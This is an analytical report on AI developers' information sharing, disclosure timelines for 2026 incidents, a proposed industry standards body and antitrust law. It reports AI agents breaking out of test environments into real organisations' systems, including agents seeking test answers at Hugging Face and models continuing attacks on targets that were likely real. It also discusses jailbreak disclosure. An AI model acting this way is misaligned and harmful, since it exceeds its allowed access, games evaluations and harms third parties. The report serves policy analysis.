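In June 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if the six members improve theirs, attackers may simply switch to another company's model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models by testing them under the same conditions and estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

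The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other developers of highly capable models. It could first send a newcomer warnings about hostile accounts, then add working jailbreaks once the newcomer had contributed something useful. Including Chinese developers would be harder. They release many of the models that members worry about, but a member would be unlikely to want to explain how it detects distillation to a company it accuses of distillation.

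Independent researchers also find jailbreaks, but they cannot use the members' channel. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has personal contacts at many developers and still finds the results uneven. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models would therefore have to find a contact at each company other than these two, even though the Forum already connects most of the relevant teams.

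### Legal protection and public knowledge

The Forum argues that companies will share more if they face less legal risk. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control rules, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to a government agency. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company that wanted to send a rival the details of a dangerous capability might therefore first have to check whether any of the rival's engineers were foreign nationals.

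Critics of voluntary sharing worry that it leaves the public uninformed. Customers cannot see the warnings members share, and a company that quietly fixes a serious flaw may never have to explain how long it left people exposed. The Forum would also leave near misses to voluntary channels, although these events would often best show the public whether a company is careful.

While a jailbreak still works, publishing it helps attackers, so even critics of secrecy should want it shared only with people who can fix it. Once every affected company has fixed it, secrecy mainly protects reputations and reduces the risk of lawsuits. Congress could protect sharing, for example by making it clearly lawful to send a rival a jailbreak, without excusing the sender from liability for the fault or from any duty to disclose it later.

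CNAS proposes that two American government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and decide what to make public. The response would depend on how severe the jailbreak is, and could range from a simple fix to withdrawing the model.

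After Fable 5, a developer might hesitate to report problems with its own model to such a body, because Anthropic lost its most powerful products within about a day of Jassy's call. A predictable process could reduce that fear by letting a company know roughly what to expect before reporting. Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels, which he thinks would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions.

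His testimony also contains some evidence for the critics. He told Congress that the hacking abilities of the latest models followed a trend visible for years but had still surprised policymakers. The Forum publishes reports on its website, and many developers talk to the government directly. But nearly three years after the Forum's founders told it to set up sharing with governments, its confidential channel served only its members. In May, the Forum was still exploring what it could appropriately share with government partners.

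## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who was told

During 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of outside organisations while taking security tests. All four companies were parties to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists cyberattacks and model autonomy among the forum's capabilities of concern, and the break-ins seem to involve both. They give some idea of whether developers warn each other about problems with their own models.

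In a test of this sort, a model tries to break into an imaginary company so that its developer can learn how much it would help a criminal. Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards, so it matters a great deal that the model cannot reach real companies. In 2026, several models did:

- In July, OpenAI's agents left the company's internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.
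- Three Claude models broke into three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic later found that another Claude model had done something similar in January.
- In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies.
- A Meta model also compromised an outside organisation, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

### How long the news took

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later assessment, and from press reports of what Google and its contractor said.

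| Case | Break-in | Developer noticed | Victims told | Government told | Public told | Break-in to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September | Unclear | September | About 8 months |
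| Meta | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | Unclear | First week of August | Unclear |
| Google, three cases | May | Late July | Date unclear | Date unclear | 18 September | About 4 months |

In Anthropic's cases, nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the break-ins. The earliest of the three went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and Anthropic announced it six days after finding it. In Google's case, nobody told the company for about two months, and it then waited another seven weeks to tell the public.

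OpenAI looks fastest to disclose, but it had less choice than the others because it could hardly have stayed silent once both companies knew what had happened. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

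OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble. It writes in its technical report that in late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were leaving messages for each other during a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The public was not told until about eight weeks after the first signs in late May.

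### The contractor behind most of the cases

Meta's, Google's and Anthropic's break-ins all happened in tests run by Irregular, a security-testing firm based in Tel Aviv. In its July post, Anthropic names Irregular as the partner whose test environment was involved in all three of its cases, and in a later assessment it attributes the January case to the same partner. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the tests behind a separate OpenAI incident, which OpenAI reported on 4 August.

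The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), a reprint from the Guardian, connects Irregular with the Hugging Face break-in as well, but OpenAI says it happened in an internal environment that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI is in a better position to know, and it had little reason to take the blame for a contractor's mistake.

In Irregular's tests, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude's instructions stated that it had no connection. In one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name happened to match a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes models from "a few" of its customers mistaking that website for their target, so models from several developers probably attacked the same real organisation. One of Google's cases fits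 this description, since Gemini broke into a real company with the same name as the invented one.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three cases, each involving a different scenario. Irregular may have been referring only to the case its customers had in common.

### Could a warning have prevented any of this?

The January break-in is the earliest known case in one of Irregular's tests. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it that month and closed the connection, the later cases in Irregular's tests, including Google's in May, would probably not have happened. But Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August, so it could not have warned anyone before then.

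Such cases were hard to spot. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that hacking tests produce logs full of suspicious activity anyway. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have about a 10% chance of seeing a break-in. If four developers each read 1,000 records and shared their findings, there would be about a 33% chance that all four would learn of one. Irregular could have searched the records of all its customers' tests without an agreement between developers to share findings.

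OpenAI had a better opportunity in late May, when it observed agents getting onto the internet from a supposedly closed test. If it had told Anthropic, Google and Meta, Anthropic might have found the April break-in within days, since it found its three cases the day after it began looking in July. Irregular could then have fixed its environment in early June. That would have been too late for Google's victims, but it could have prevented any later break-ins in June or July. It is impossible to say how many there were, because Anthropic has not dated two of its three cases and the date of Meta's is unclear.

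OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open, so details of the flaw would not have helped Anthropic. A more general warning, such as "check whether your test agents can reach the internet", would have been more useful and would have revealed fewer of OpenAI's secrets.

Hugging Face would have benefited most from better warnings within OpenAI. The staff who saw the agents' messages in May and June did not get their significance across to the leaders in charge of incident response. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner, and estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security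 team more than a day before the break-in.

### The private warnings on record

None of these accounts describes a developer privately warning a rival before going public. Developers may still have done so, since the Forum's channel is confidential, engineers at different companies know each other, and a company that received a tip might not mention it. But Anthropic says it began its own search because of OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it had received no private warning specific enough to start one earlier.

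Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular writes that it acted after working with one of its customers, presumably Anthropic. Anthropic's findings therefore reached its rivals within days, without Anthropic having to speak to them.

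A shared contractor can act as the mediator that Farrell and Rabin describe. Irregular could tell Google that Gemini had got out of its test without revealing which other customer had discovered the fault. This discretion also delayed public disclosure. A report on 7 August was headlined *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026), and Google confirmed its cases six weeks later. Irregular says it held back its own account until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their procedures.

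OpenAI also gave one quick warning before the Hugging Face break-in. On 6 July, the day after its staff began investigating the outage, it reported a flaw in JFrog's software to the company. Reporting flaws to the maker is normal practice in computer security, and a repair protects every customer, including rival AI developers. But OpenAI did not tell those rivals that a group of agents had worked together to get out of a test. The agents soon found another flaw in the same software.

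### Why a company might wait

Companies often do not know at first what happened. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at its rival Thinking Machines, publicly asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know, for example, whether the agent in charge knew what its subordinate agents were doing. OpenAI promised to publish a report after finishing its review, and did so on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

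Anthropic says that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis of its three cases. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks that Claude tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that one model, Claude Mythos 5, would have carried on even with clearer signs that its targets were real.

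Anthropic could have reduced this problem by publishing the facts in July and the explanation later. Other developers only needed to know that their tests might be connected to the internet, not what Claude had believed.

Victims may also want privacy. To protect the three organisations, Anthropic did not name them and at first released only one transcript. Two of them had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had still not reached the third when it published. Waiting for the third to answer could have delayed the announcement indefinitely. A developer can still warn its rivals without delay, because the warning can leave out the victim's name.

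Lawyers have reasons to be cautious too. A company that announces a break-in admits that its product got into someone else's computers, and it cannot know whether the victim will sue. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, although Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in its response, and the experts hired to assist them included the security company CrowdStrike. American companies often organise investigations this way because it can keep some findings confidential in a later lawsuit. The arrangement does not show that OpenAI's lawyers delayed anything.

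A company preparing to sell shares on a stock market has a reason to withhold bad news that could lower the price, but investors may sue if they later learn that it concealed a serious incident. The companies' accounts of events do not link the timing of any announcement to a share sale, though a company would be very unlikely to volunteer that reason.

Google explained more simply that it did not think the matter required an announcement. Gemini had stopped in all three cases after detecting that it had reached real companies, and Google said that Gemini had done no damage. Google also made sure that the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it notified authorities. This argument is reasonable if disclosure is meant to help victims, but weaker if it is meant to help other developers, who could learn as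 much from an agent that stopped in time as from one that did not.

### What changed after OpenAI spoke

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of its own tests, which it says it did because of OpenAI's announcement. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to search too. By the end of the following week, Meta had disclosed its case and OpenAI had disclosed its own incident in a test run by Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the fault in Irregular's tests did not cause this incident.

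OpenAI's announcement clearly led to Anthropic's search. It probably also influenced Meta indirectly, because that search led to Irregular's warning. It is harder to tell whether Meta would have published anything if Anthropic had kept quiet.

A rough calculation suggests why one disclosure makes the next more likely. Suppose a company's reputation suffers 10 units of damage if it announces a break-in and 30 if a journalist reveals it. The company does better to stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. After a competitor has disclosed a similar case, an announcement looks less unusual and might do only 6 units of damage, which lowers that threshold to one in five. Journalists will also be questioning the contractor's other customers, which makes exposure more likely.

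Google waited anyway, and confirmed its cases on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Waiting may have spared it some criticism. According to The Irish Times, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic stop developing their technology after they disclosed their cases. A company that sees its competitors criticised for being open may conclude that they should have kept quiet.

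A company that discloses second can also compare itself with the first. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways its own cases differed. For example, it said its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic later reran that model from various points in the incident and found that it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Readers could not have discovered this in July, and Anthropic corrected the impression itself.

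Anthropic discovered its January case while gathering records for METR, an outside reviewer that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The signed agreement between Anthropic and METR gives METR eight weeks to investigate, which the two can extend, and lets it see records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may give METR confidential information.

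### Proposals and pledges

The break-ins led to several proposals for sharing such news sooner. Irregular wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate after an incident, with rules agreed beforehand for sharing evidence such as transcripts. Agreeing on these rules early would help because a contractor that has just found a break-in has to consult a worried customer before it can show anything to that customer's rivals. OpenAI's plan for future incidents covers escalating them within the company and notifying affected parties, but not notifying rival developers.

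Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with 37 founding members, including Microsoft and Hugging Face. Members can share open AI models, data and security tools, which would help a victim defend itself but would not oblige a developer to report an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among the founders. Forkast reports that the four declined to join, but Straight Arrow News ran the headline *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

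According to Mint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed both an industry body for safety standards and a formal process for telling the government about significant AI incidents. His support doesn't commit OpenAI to anything until such a process exists. Existing rules may miss cases like the one at Hugging Face. That break-in fell below California's reporting threshold, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had used that model only internally and never meant to release it.

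The most prominent joint pledge came on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris call for AI safety and security after a video meeting with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. Signatories promised to improve information sharing and early warning, particularly about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluations and make sure they can shut a model down when necessary.

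Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatories:

| Group | Signed |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

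BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their governments are not among the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models differently. The call remains open for them to sign.

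The signatories face few consequences for breaking their promises. The French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The pledge could still have some effect, because if OpenAI or Anthropic concealed another break-in for months, journalists and the other signatories could point to its chief executive's public promise.

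But OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious cases without such a promise. Google, which had kept its cases from the public until a newspaper found out, did not sign. Even if Google had signed before its break-ins, the pledge might not have led it to disclose them, because the pledge concerns serious incidents and Google did not consider its own serious enough to announce.

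## The plan for a joint safety standards body

Google decided for itself that its break-ins were not worth announcing. A common rule would leave companies less room for such decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing an organisation that could write such a rule, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### From an essay to a named organisation

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for an American body that would test the most capable AI models before release. He had spent months describing the idea privately to the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said the other leaders broadly agreed with it, and he hoped the body would be running by the end of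 the year.

The companies had a practical reason to want fixed rules. After the government's order on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

The three chief executives disagreed about who should make the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their preferences with existing institutions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the one that regulates aviation. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

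Three days after Hassabis published his version, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

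On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly and to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman and Hassabis both praised it. Their companies had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said they had been going on since Hassabis's proposal.

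Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A working group was considering candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a candidate for scientific adviser. 李 writes that the group had not contacted everyone on its list, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

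By early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. The later of their two target dates has not passed, so their silence is only weak evidence that the plan has failed. But Hassabis's hope for a working body within the year now looks unrealistic.

### What a private regulator can do without the government

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, watches for market manipulation and resolves disputes. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a nonprofit funded by its members' fees. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, must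 approve most of its new rules and can overturn its penalties.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis kept the link with government but suggested starting with a voluntary stage, in which developers would share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The voluntary stage would be a pilot, and companies would know from the start that the tests might become mandatory.

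| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported plan for SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Yes, by the SEC | Yes | No |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Developers of frontier models, at first voluntarily | Undecided |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Unknown |

Without a law behind it, SAFA could not keep a model off the market. It could publish a bad result or expel the developer, and members could sign a contract that allowed it to fine them. But a company could refuse to sign, or leave when the contract ended.

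Suppose a developer expects to fail a test, and failing would delay its launch by 60 days at a cost of $5 million a day, or $300 million in total. If SAFA's only penalty is expulsion, the developer has a financial reason to wait only if expulsion would cost it more than $300 million in lost customers and damage to its reputation. A broker seldom faces such a choice, because expulsion from FINRA would cost it most of its business.

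SAFA could make expulsion a stronger deterrent by persuading others to rely on its standards. If banks and hospitals bought only models that had passed its tests, developers would be more reluctant to leave. This would take time, and customers would first have to believe that the tests were rigorous enough to rely on.

The lack of a supervisor could also hurt the companies SAFA examines. A small developer that considered a test unfair would have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to, and might have to complain to an organisation that its largest competitors founded.

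### Four reported functions

According to 李, the companies want SAFA to:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The rules on incidents could make the quickest difference. If developers had to report any unauthorised entry within a week of discovering it, Google would have reported Gemini's break-ins by early August instead of confirming them in September, and could not have argued that they were too minor to report. The effect would depend on who received the reports, which the published accounts do not specify. A confidential report to SAFA might help other developers without the public learning of the incident.

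SAFA would make existing promises more specific. Hassabis wants frontier developers to maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key personnel, for example, but almost any company could claim to do both. SAFA might specify which employees a company must vet and how often it must repeat the checks. The companies that made the promises would then help decide what counts as keeping them, and they might choose standards they already meet.

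Qualifications for auditors would help outsiders judge whether an auditor was competent, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the qualified auditors or restrict what that auditor could see. SAFA could reduce the problem of lenient choices by assigning auditors itself, though none of the accounts mentions such a plan.

### Decisions the companies had not made

The working group had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. If it only wrote standards, it would need only a small staff and would learn few secrets. If it also ran tests, it would need expensive computing power and access to unreleased models, and it would have to convince Google that nothing about the next Gemini would reach OpenAI. This would be harder than in the companies' 2025 pilot or under the 2026 draft contract, since both covered only models already on sale.

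The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt it has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. Capacity reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment, so the companies may have had trouble finding someone to negotiate a lasting division of work with.

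CAISI could handle tests that need government secrets, such as whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, while SAFA tests for deception and attempts to escape monitoring. If both tested for the same danger, they would need a way to settle disagreements, because a developer that failed at CAISI and passed at SAFA would advertise the SAFA result.

SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Hassabis suggests setting minimum scores on a group of benchmarks and updating them regularly. This seems more objective than naming companies, but whoever chooses the benchmarks largely determines which developers are covered. If the threshold were slightly below the best models of SAFA's founders, they would mostly be regulating themselves, while a much lower threshold would also cover many smaller competitors.

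A developer near the threshold might deliberately score lower on a benchmark to avoid the tests. Hassabis expects the opposite, because he thinks companies will find the title of frontier developer prestigious. He may be right about a company trying to attract investors, but a company in a hurry to launch would probably care more about the 30 days.

The rules on membership were also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It was unclear whether they could help write those standards in the meantime.

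### What each company committed itself to by speaking

Hassabis's private briefings carried little risk for Google. If an official or a rival disliked part of the plan, Hassabis could change it without anyone else noticing. Publishing the plan gave opponents something to attack, but it also won useful support. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea within a week.

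In the essay, Hassabis committed Google to very little. He asked the United States to create the body but did not promise that Google would submit its next model if the government did nothing. He was more open to criticism on timing, because he had told a journalist that he wanted the body to be operating within months.

OpenAI can no longer use waiting for the government as an excuse. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. That month, he also wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies on a voluntary effort "with or without government support", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. OpenAI named Anthropic and Google on 15 September, which made it harder for either to leave the talks quietly. But OpenAI promised only to work on standards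 and gave no date for following them.

For Anthropic, the drawback was mainly political. Amodei had asked for a federal agency with power to block releases, and Congress might see a voluntary body as a reason not to create one. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company tested its systems and published details, but that this should not be completely voluntary, according to The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*. Lehane likewise wrote that industry standards would complement mandatory rules rather than replace them.

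These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. A company that mainly wanted to delay regulation would make them too, so they are not what Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. They would be more convincing if a company paid several years of SAFA's budget in advance or gave SAFA an unreleased model to test, since an insincere company would be reluctant to do either.

The talks may have helped bring the companies' plans together. In July, their chief executives favoured three different institutions, but by September all the companies were working on a version of Hassabis's. The White House's demand that they agree first probably helped too, since no company could expect to get anything from the government by holding out for its preferred institution.

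### Objections from competitors and sceptics

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Whether competition law allows such talks is a separate dispute.

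Rules that suit a large company can ruin a small one. If preparing a model for SAFA's tests cost $20 million, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. The larger company might support the rule even if it did little for safety.

Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this concern. It exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups, and he told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. But the three companies' working group was choosing candidates for SAFA's first leaders before anyone else had a vote. An exempt company could also lose business if customers insisted on models that SAFA had tested.

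BetaKit reports that Cohere later signed the Paris call, which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. This supports Gomez's claim that he does not oppose standards as such.

Huang objected more fundamentally, calling the most alarming predictions about AI irresponsible and saying that the idea of it destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it could lose sales if SAFA ever coordinated a slowdown, which Hassabis's proposal allows. That is a reason to treat Huang's view with caution, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. But the case for common tests doesn't depend on predictions of extinction, because AI agents had already broken into real companies.

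Developers of open models have a more specific reason to worry. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, whereas OpenAI can keep filters around GPT-5.6. SAFA would favour closed models if it tested models together with their filters, but without filters it might find two models equally dangerous even though criminals could easily misuse only one of them.

Open models also make testing before release more important, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release, but this would help much less with an open model. He would give open-source developers seats on the board, which would at least let them argue about how the tests should apply to their models.

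Another sceptic, who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution that does not necessarily solve the problem. The Forum already had safety standards among its aims. SAFA would add something if it ran tests or could penalise members, but its founders had not decided whether it would do either. Bill Gates also said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, thought self-regulation was appropriate because governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing industry, though she wanted key governments and the public involved.

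### The White House accord

While planning SAFA, the three companies also joined a wider accord with the Trump administration, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. Zuckerberg's Meta and Huang's Nvidia therefore accepted a voluntary arrangement, despite their opposition to the earlier plan for a regulator.

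The accord probably required less of its signatories. Each sets up its own controls, hires its own auditor, and has a committee of its own board review the results. None has to give a model to a body that its competitors helped create, or wait for that body's approval before a launch.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to set dates, with Elon Musk's SpaceX attending rather than xAI. CNA reports these deadlines:

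| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

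The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But its deadlines make it easier to check than most of what the companies have said about SAFA. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because a company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor with a narrow assignment and little access.

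The companies have also agreed to hire auditors before SAFA has set qualifications for them. If SAFA later adopts strict requirements, some of its founders may have to replace auditors they have just hired, which gives them a reason to prefer requirements those auditors already meet.

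## Antitrust law and talks between rivals

Five days after Aidan Gomez accused the largest American developers of forming a cartel, four of those developers' customers made a similar accusation in court. Their lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 American law against agreements that restrain trade. Most of the cooperation AI developers have tried so far probably carries little risk under this law. The customers allege an agreement to improve models more slowly, which would be riskier.

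### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when two or more parties agree on something. A developer that decides by itself to hold back a model for a year does not break it, but two developers that agree to do so might.

Rivals can form an agreement that violates antitrust law without signing anything. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing deal, so if companies could defend themselves by saying their deal was non-binding, nearly every cartel would be excused. The Supreme Court has described the necessary agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and a plaintiff can prove it with indirect evidence. In disputes over preliminary agreements, by contrast, judges ask whether the parties meant to be legally bound. A letter of intent between two developers could therefore help to prove an antitrust violation even if it didn't oblige them to go ahead.

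In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. His letter named all eight, so each knew that he had asked the others. The distributors then did most of what he asked. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct evidence that they had discussed the letter with each other.

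A public statement, like that letter, can invite a rival to collude. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC can challenge such an invitation under a separate law even if the rival never accepts it.

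Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company might have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had not alleged enough to make an agreement plausible. If two developers each paused training after a break-in by their own agents, a court would probably need more evidence than the pauses themselves to infer an agreement.

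### Why limiting output is treated more severely

Courts judge most agreements between companies under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that the agreement also helped competition, perhaps by giving customers a safer product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. These cases take a long time, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

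Courts usually presume, without any such inquiry, that agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts presume this because limiting output is one of the main ways a cartel raises prices, and it seldom benefits customers.

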